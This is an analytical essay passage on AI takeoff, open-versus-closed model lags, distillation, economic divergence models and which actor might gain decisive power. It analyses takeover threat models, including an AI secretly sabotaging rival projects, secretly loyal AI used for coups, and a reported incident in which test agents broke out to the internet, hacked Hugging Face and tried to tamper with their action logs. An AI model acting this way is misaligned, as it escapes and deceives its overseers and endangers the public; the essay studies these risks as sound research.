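- *Software, chip technology and chip production.* The chance rises to about 90%. This needs mines, power stations, construction and robots, so it would spread power across heavy industry. China and the Gulf states might have an advantage here, because they can build quickly and regulate less.

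The fastest route to superhuman AI therefore requires cooperation from the fewest people. The slower routes involve more owners, but perhaps only a few more. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If it shared power with the leading AI company and the leading chip maker, three companies would hold power instead of one, and most people would still have none.

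The feedback loops could also run one after another. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows, and growth in chips later drives further progress at a slower pace. A leader that reached the thousandfold improvement first would be far ahead for a few months. Its rivals would then reach the same plateau, unless the leader had used those months to stop them.

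### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score so far on its capabilities index. It then looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that open model. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. That is between the scores of two closed models, GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the end of April, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 had reached 158.2.

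The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient; if the open model must instead have the higher central estimate, the average lag is six months.

Other measurements come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

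| Who measured | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
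| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 |

The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was closer to a model eight months old. It scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages.

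An online essay, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference between public and private test results may arise because outside companies host the open models badly during private tests. If most of the difference is real, the four-month lag would be closer to the eight months that CAISI found.

The lag also changes over time. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so its 2026 result showed a smaller gap. But it warned that open models might not reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A joint assessment that summer (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

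A lead of a few months is short compared with the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States. Some of the open models are also very cheap to run. A long simulated cyberattack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed fewer steps.

### How followers keep up

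*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do it with their own models to make cheaper versions, and academics do it for research. The practice is contentious when a company distils a competitor's model, which the leading American companies forbid in their terms of service.

A follower sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and uses the answers as training data. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that describe the practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba. They warned that relying too heavily on this practice could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

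On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's newest commercial one. Defense One (2026) reports that the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

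Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, had given a more modest account five months earlier in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is probably not the main reason they keep up. It lets them shorten or skip parts of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model. She also credited them with real innovation.

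The agencies' evidence shows how hard the companies tried, but not how much they gained. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar ability with several times less computing power. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Using the outputs well also takes research. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse.

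Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, doubts that the gains from distillation will last, because American companies are getting better at detecting it (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Even undetected distillation mainly helps a company catch up, because it teaches a model what another model can already do. A company that wants to take the lead also needs its own ideas.

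Toner points out that an important algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. These moves help leaders as well as followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders can also read whatever the followers publish.

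Theft is less common but could close a gap faster. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops AI. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. Toner doesn't describe any of these as a theft of a leading model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. That file is probably several terabytes, so stealing it would be hard but possible, and the thief could run the model immediately.

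### Models nobody outside can use

All the measured lags compare models that outsiders can test, but the models that matter most for an intelligence explosion may be ones that only their developer can use. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Epoch AI's data, for example, list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as an unreleased system with no score on the general index.

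Suppose a leader uses each new model for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. If the follower releases its own model immediately, the real lag is seven months. Distillation can't shorten the first three months, because nobody outside can send questions to the model during that time.

A company has strong commercial reasons to release its models, since revenue from customers pays for its chips and those customers would otherwise go to a competitor. These reasons could weaken during an intelligence explosion, because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research, which would be getting more valuable by the month. A company could compromise by selling its second-best model, or by selling its best one only to customers it trusts.

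Open models also depend on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing them. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently moved towards closed ones. If the best followers stopped publishing their models, the gap between the leading companies might stay the same while the public fell much further behind.

Followers usually have fewer chips as well. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a leader has ten times a follower's chips and a four-month lead in software, which multiplies its advantage by 1.9 at today's pace, it can run about 19 times as much AI research labour. If the follower stole the software, the leader could still run ten times as much. Epoch AI concludes that innovation, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of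 chips.

Anthropic likewise argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in tighter controls on their chips, but the spending figures also support this argument. Over the next two or three years, export controls and the American boom in data centres could widen the gap in computing power. Chinese companies might narrow it by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or, eventually, making better ones at home.

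### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that diffusion could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He argued in an exchange with Davidson that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as usual in one country, engineers elsewhere who bought its newest machine would need several months to work out how to make one, and by then it would be long out of date. Like Bostrom, he expects leaks and human spying to nearly stop once AIs do the research.

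Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. Someone copying a machine has more clues than its inventor had, including the machine itself, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing.

Their disagreement comes down to a ratio. Suppose copying takes $c$ months today, and that AI makes the leader's research $s$ times as fast and the follower's copying $k$ times as fast. While the follower copies, the leader advances by

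$$c \times \frac{s}{k}$$

months of progress at today's pace. If $c$ is 4 and $s$ is 10, a follower without AI falls 40 months behind. A follower whose copying is also ten times as fast falls only 4 months behind, the same as now.

In this form, Kokotajlo's argument is too strong for the early part of a takeoff. Anyone with enough chips can already run an AI that is four to eight months old, so no serious follower would have to work at human speed. But his argument gets stronger as progress accelerates, because an AI that is six months old is then much worse than the current one. He notes that in *AI 2027*, when the leader's research is 100 times as fast as normal, a project six months behind has not quite reached the level of a superhuman coder. Even at that level, AI might make research only about five times as fast. If copying also became five times as fast, a job that takes four months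 now would take the follower 0.8 months, and in that time the leader would make 80 months of progress at the normal rate.

Davidson agreed that copying could be too slow in such a case, but pointed out that followers might be able to rent the leader's AI. If two American companies were closely matched, each would want foreign customers, and a German manufacturer could use their best systems to copy American products. A single company that had developed both the AI and the products would have good reason to forbid this. Close competition between two leaders may therefore help followers more than spying would.

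Some delays also slow the leader down. A training run that takes three months holds up the leader as well as its followers, and the leader can't do ten times as much research without finding a way around it. Followers might learn the same workaround, but if it involves using more chips, knowing it won't help them much.

### What four months is worth

The lags in the table measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal while everyone advances at a steady pace, so a follower four months behind needs four more months to reach that level. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's.

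They diverge during an explosion. Suppose the leader automates its research and then accelerates as Chan and colleagues calculate, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the last. One rival automates four months later and follows the same path, while another never automates and continues at today's pace.

| Months since the leader automated | Lead over the rival that automates | Lead over the rival that never does |
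|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 16 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 17 | 20 times | 54 times |

Whether the rival automates makes almost no difference for the first eight months. The lead hardly changes in that time, so an outsider who looked only at the gap would see little cause for alarm. Nine months later, the rival that automated is still only four months behind, but it is 20 times less efficient than the leader. At today's pace, it would need 19 or 20 months to reach the leader's level at that point.

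This calculation assumes that automation does not speed up research immediately. If it made software progress eight times as fast overnight, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the leader would do 32 months' worth of work in its first four months. It would be about 140 times as efficient as its rival on the day the rival automated. If both then advanced at the same steady pace, the ratio would stay the same, but a rival that never automated would continue to fall behind.

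Secrecy matters even more in this second case. If the leader kept its models to itself for three extra months, and this delayed the rival's automation by three months, the lag would grow from four months to seven and the leader's advantage would rise from about 140 times to about 5,600 times.

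## How a slow takeoff could still produce one winner

A takeoff that lasts twenty years gives rivals time to copy a leader that is six months ahead, but it also gives the leader time to turn a small advantage into a large one. People who expect a slow takeoff to keep power spread out often compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which produced no single winner. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but argued that a single project might still win.

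### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo estimates that a great power of the last 300 years would have needed a lead of about thirty years to conquer everyone else. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also borrows chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

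If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep such a lead, because leaks and spying depend on people and would speed up much less than research. The project also wouldn't have to sell its inventions to survive, since investors were already willing to fund AI companies through years of losses. He saw a 30% or greater chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in Christiano's slow takeoff.

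The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. Germany in 1939 relied on imported fuel and metals that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantities, so its tanks might soon have stopped. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its opponents' weapons mostly dated from the 1980s. It won quickly but lost the country twenty years later. The thirty-year figure also applies to great powers, which already own a large part of the world, so a company would presumably need a much longer lead.

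Kokotajlo's own scenario has the leader's advantage narrowing to six months during the takeoff. At 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, which passes the thirty-year mark only near the top of the range. (The essay gives 15 to 150 years, which would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast by then.)

### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which the essay's critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused the number of ideas by which the leader is ahead with the time its rival needs to catch up.

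He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But most of a project's ideas come from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly while the cars go much faster, so the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

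Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, so its rival is three years behind. Progress then becomes about ten times as fast. Public research now supplies both projects with 900 ideas a year, while the leader secretly finds another 100 and the rival another 90. After three years the leader is 330 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 990 ideas a year, so it is only four months behind. By Kokotajlo's historical rule, the leader needs a lead of thirty years at the old pace or three at the new one. Either is about 3,000 ideas, and the leader's lead has grown only from 300 to 330.

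The same problem affects any argument that assumes a constant six-month lead through an accelerating takeoff. The lead stays constant if each project relies on its own secret work, which is plausible when automated researchers do nearly everything in-house, but it shrinks if most progress is shared. Shared progress is a large part of what people mean by a soft takeoff.

Kokotajlo thought several things could lengthen a lead. The project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, its products may improve as more people use them, and it can lobby for regulations that slow its competitors. But these advantages would have to be very strong. He wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

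He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to be doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The example above only modestly supports this guess. A leader that found 300 of its 1,000 yearly ideas itself, against 150 for its rival, would be 750 ideas ahead after three years, which is a lead of less than eleven months and far short of 3,000 ideas. The guess therefore depends on something the example leaves out, such as secret ideas that speed up the leader's own research. Leaks that stay at human speed, which Kokotajlo still expected, would also help the leader, though he was unsure whether they would help enough.

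He also pointed out that a small organisation can win by taking control of a large one. A company could not fight the United States, but it might take over the American government through lobbying and activism that its technology made unusually effective. Christiano, who doubted that a company could outgrow everyone else, agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

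### A narrower advantage

The thirty-year comparison is about being better at nearly everything. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that an AI might need much less, only enough ability in some form of attack to overcome everyone else's defences against it. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge could be enough. In Sotala's example, an AI with only moderate skill at logistics and production overwhelms the world's defences against biological weapons, then rebuilds with drone factories it bought legally.

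Rebuilding is the hard part, because an AI that destroyed the economy would also lose its electricity and supply of chips. A slow takeoff could make rebuilding easier if robots already ran most power stations and factories by the time of the attack. But it would also give governments years to improve their defences, so it is unclear which side gains more from the extra time.

An AI might act before it was likely to win. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala defines a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning ten million or more deaths. Suppose two AIs could each dominate the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, if waiting would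 make that chance slimmer.

A major advantage is not enough to make anyone a winner. Several AIs could each cause a disaster before people stopped them, leaving the world poorer and no more united. Such an advantage still matters here because the usual reassurance about a slow takeoff, that many comparable systems would restrain one another, depends on those systems being able to wait safely.

Sotala also describes a gradual route that requires neither an attack nor a hard takeoff. In this scenario, Google starts following an AI's strategic advice, which keeps making the company richer. Google becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code that few people understand quietly sabotages other AI projects. This sabotage could keep rivals behind even if Google's lead would otherwise have been short.

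### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson argues that a country might also come to dominate without attacking or sabotaging anybody, by growing faster than the others for long enough. If two countries both grow by 2% a year, the ratio between their economies stays the same, but if growth rates rise with the size of the economy, the larger one pulls further ahead.

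Davidson expects this to happen once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country can then use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.) In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is its starting output and $k$ is the same for everyone. This is the smooth curve with a fixed end date from the discussion of Christiano's definition, except that a larger economy has an earlier end date.

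Suppose a leading country produces 60% of the world's output and grows 6% a year, while the rest of the world grows 4%. Suppose also that the leader and the rest of the world don't trade or copy each other's technology.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

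This takeoff lasts long enough to count as soft, and the balance of power seems to change little in the first ten years. The leader pulls ahead mostly in the last few years, when its economy is doubling in less than a year. Davidson thinks even faster growth is possible and that economies could eventually double in weeks.

Countries that trade share the benefits of one another's growth, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world alone.

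Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be a little over 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

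No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it might have to reinvent ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, so it could credibly threaten to stop trading and might use that threat to negotiate a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually.

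He thinks the cost could be small because an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon recover. But the cost depends heavily on timing. In the example above, a fall to a third of previous output would take the leader 33 years to make up if it happened in year 0, and 3.3 years if it happened in year 15. A leader therefore has good reason to keep trading until its economy is growing very fast, and its rivals can use those years to copy its technology.

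Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is why Japan and China could grow much faster than the United States for decades. Companies would want to sell their AI and their machines abroad, and buyers could learn from them. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph of how the model's performance improved as it used more computing power to think.

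A country that leads in AI might also fail to keep factories at home. AI can tell people how to build better robots, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell instructions to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the first generation of self-replicating robots in Germany, so the next generation would start out there too. But the robots' location doesn't determine who would control them. American companies might still collect most of the profits and use them to buy the factories, or instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy anything.

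Davidson tentatively concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow everyone else if it had more than half of world output, accepted slower growth for a time, and made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also make the effort. To do so, an ordinary democracy would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly countries.

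Members of a winning bloc might also worry, like Bostrom's conspirators, that some of them would later shut out the rest. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its country from breaking away.

A lead in output could still be temporary, because followers catch up once the leader runs out of things to invent. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the energy that doesn't, it would keep its 90% share of output even after everyone had the same technology.

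This would be much harder for a single company. It would control little besides AI, while the rest of the world owns about \$400 trillion of buildings, machines and other physical capital. Davidson calculates that a company starting with \$1 trillion of physical capital could pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to his estimate for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for almost nine years. This route is therefore more likely to work in a fast takeoff than a slow one, and Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely.

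### Two blocs and three gaps

Davidson treats output as a single quantity and diffusion as an objection to overcome. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models both in the same equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). The title refers to a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter.

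The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap $x$ is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap $z$ is how much more its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap $h$ is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. If a gap doubles twice, a leader that was 3 times ahead becomes 9 times ahead and then 81 times ahead.

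The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change like this:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z.$$

If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the technology gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader. A negative $\lambda_z$ does the same for deployment. The other two terms push the gaps apart. Using AI more widely generates experience and data that improve it, at a rate $\beta$, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate $\rho$. When both $\lambda$ terms are negative, the gaps grow if

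$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

For example, if both gaps fade at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the follower catches up. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the leader pulls away. Two equal gaps would then lose 20% a year to copying and gain 30% from each other, so both would grow by 10% a year. This happens even though the AI does no research on itself, because the leader learns from its customers faster than the follower learns from the leader.

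Wider use eventually runs into a shortage of hardware, which slows the leader down. But the leader is also richer and can buy more hardware. Let $\mu$ measure how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and let $\lambda_h$ be the rate at which the hardware gap fades. If investment responds quickly, the gaps now grow if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu).$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2 and both gaps fading at 15% a year, the follower catches up if $\mu$ is 0.05 and falls further behind if it is 0.1. Sytsma treats 0.1 as a wartime effort that puts about a tenth of national output into AI infrastructure.

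Finally, a technology gap widens by itself if $\lambda_x$ is positive, because the leader's better AI improves AI faster than the follower can copy the improvements. $\lambda_x$ differs from $r$, the returns to research effort, which excludes copying. Even if $r$ were above 1, fast enough copying would make $\lambda_x$ negative.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In half of the runs, investment followed productivity immediately, and in the other half it built up slowly from savings. The table gives the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close and the share in which the leader became 100 times richer per person within 20 years.

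| Head start | Gaps close, fast / slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gaps tended to grow but did not reach a hundredfold in time. Many of these leaders would hardly look dominant, since after 20 years they were on average only about 30% richer than the followers.

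A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but had almost no effect on how often the gaps closed, because in the equations the coefficients determine whether a gap grows, while the head start determines how large it is when it begins to grow. Slow investment mostly delayed the leader rather than stopping it.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive $\lambda_x$. Another 80 got there mainly by turning income into hardware, and only 2 by learning from deployment alone, because wider use usually led to a hardware shortage first. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, although some runs took only three. These times are long enough to count as soft takeoffs.

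Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The next table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

| Policy | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
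| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When progress was self-reinforcing, even strong denial usually delayed the result by only about a year. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial prevented only about a quarter of these cases even at the earliest starting point Sytsma tried. The policies left $\lambda_x$ positive in most cases, so the gap kept compounding.

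The figures for denial may overstate what real followers could achieve. To deny a richer rival chips, a country has to control something the rival can't replace. The Netherlands has ASML, but most countries have no equivalent.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma warns against reading the first table as a forecast that one bloc has about an even chance of becoming 100 times richer. The table's results depend on the ranges chosen for the simulations, which drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and with the other ranges in the model, a positive $\lambda_x$ always makes the gaps grow. The chosen ranges therefore guaranteed that about 62% of the runs would diverge.

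The simulations are more informative if one separates the two kinds of run. About 2,500 should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and 1,942 of them reached a hundredfold gap, which is 78%. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is about 5%. Somebody who thinks self-reinforcing progress has a probability of $p$ would therefore expect a hundredfold gap with a probability of roughly

$$0.78p + 0.05(1-p).$$

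That is about 50% if $p$ is 62%, as in the simulations, but only about 20% if $p$ is 20%. Both figures assume the rest of the model is right, including how large $\lambda_x$ is likely to be if it is positive.

The upper limit of 0.50 is poorly supported. Sytsma assumed that automating research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. Combined with today's pace, these assumptions imply that the gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies $\lambda_x$ by the size of the gap, so a gap of 2 widens by 1.0 a year and a gap of 4 by 2.0, a further acceleration that the estimate doesn't justify.

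The values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ are no better supported. Sytsma drew each uniformly between 0 and 1 and says there is no precedent to base them on. When $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both negative, their product is at most about 0.11, and $\beta\rho$ exceeds that in nearly two-thirds of random draws. Smaller values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ would make learning from deployment look much less dangerous.

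The model also assumes that copying does not get stronger as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, a gap that grows without limit in the model might instead settle at a very large but finite size. The model leaves out alliances, third countries and the possibility of losing control of an AI. A hundredfold income gap would not necessarily give the richer country control of others. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet North Korea has nuclear weapons and its own government.

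I would therefore put more weight on the conditions than on the percentages.

Researchers could check whether these conditions hold by measuring how fast followers copy the leader, how much companies learn from their customers, and how much of its income the leader spends on hardware.

### If people still matter to production

Sytsma's main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. A unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work no matter how much AI is already in use, so a leader can keep expanding its workforce as long as it can add hardware. An appendix relaxes the assumption of perfect substitution by using an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, like the one that measures how well researchers can replace chips. Sytsma finds that imperfect substitution can slow the divergence but does not necessarily prevent it.

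The elasticity matters a great deal for augmented workers. Suppose a bloc doubles what each of its workers can do and keeps the same amount of AI. Sytsma's formula gives these increases in its total effective labour:

| AI labour compared with human labour | Perfect substitutes | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 46% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 21% | 83% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 8% | 98% |

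If AI can easily replace people, augmentation matters less as AI spreads. A follower could double the ability of its whole population and hardly narrow the gap with the leader. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, is below 1, people become the bottleneck, and augmenting them becomes more valuable as AI spreads. The leader would then gain little from adding hardware unless it also had enough capable people to work with it.

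Different kinds of work probably belong in different columns. In the diagnostic experiments, adding a doctor did not measurably improve on the AI alone, as one would expect of close substitutes. OpenAI's agents still need people to steer them through much of their research, which puts that work closer to the last column, but the need is shrinking. A slow takeoff would give people more years in which their work still mattered. Sytsma notes that if AI eventually became a perfect substitute, people would have economic value only through what they owned. A bloc could then become 100 times richer while most of its citizens depended on whoever owned the AI.

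## Who the single actor would be, and how a fast takeoff could produce none

Whoever finishes a hard takeoff first has a far better AI than anyone else. To rule, they also need people or machines that carry out orders, a safe place to run the computers, and enough time before others react. An AI, a company and a government would each be short of different things.

### What each candidate would lack

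An AI with its own aims would gain most directly, because the new ability would belong to it. It could also run many copies that work together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking hacking tests separately. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. No person had organised this, though it was far from a seizure of power.

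Such an AI would still depend on people to run its power stations and chip factories, and they could switch off its computers unless it had copied itself elsewhere. If each model trains the next during the takeoff, the AI would also have to pass its goals on to every successor, even though its human developers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

A company would have the AI before anyone else and might know about it for months before outsiders did. But the company has no army or courts, and its data centres stand on land that some government controls. To be the single actor, it would have to win that government over, hide from it, or become able to defeat it before the government reacted.

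A government has soldiers, police and taxes, but it usually doesn't control the AI. It could take over a company's project, but in a three-month takeoff its officials would have only three months to understand what was happening and act. It would also face other governments, some with nuclear weapons. Some leaders already expect a single winner. In September 2026 President Trump said that superintelligence would produce a winner and a loser, and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That expectation can speed up a race even if it is wrong.

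A coalition of countries might together have the AI, the chip factories and the armies. But it would make decisions slowly, and its members would have only weeks to agree on what to do. Whichever member kept the trained model could also act without the others.

The remaining candidate is a small group inside a company or government, the subject of a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), *AI-enabled coups*. The likeliest plotters, in their view, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and they think it could happen even in established democracies. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern, and any of them might refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

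- *Replacement.* Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- *Secret loyalty.* Developers build AI that secretly obeys one person. For example, military robots might pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- *Exclusive access.* A few officials keep superhuman AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

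A hard takeoff helps most with exclusive access, because a model a few months newer than the public one could be far better. Replacing an army takes longer, since factories have to build the robots and the armed forces have to adopt them. A slow takeoff may be more dangerous in this respect, because a leader could replace people a few at a time without ever giving any of them an order shocking enough to refuse.

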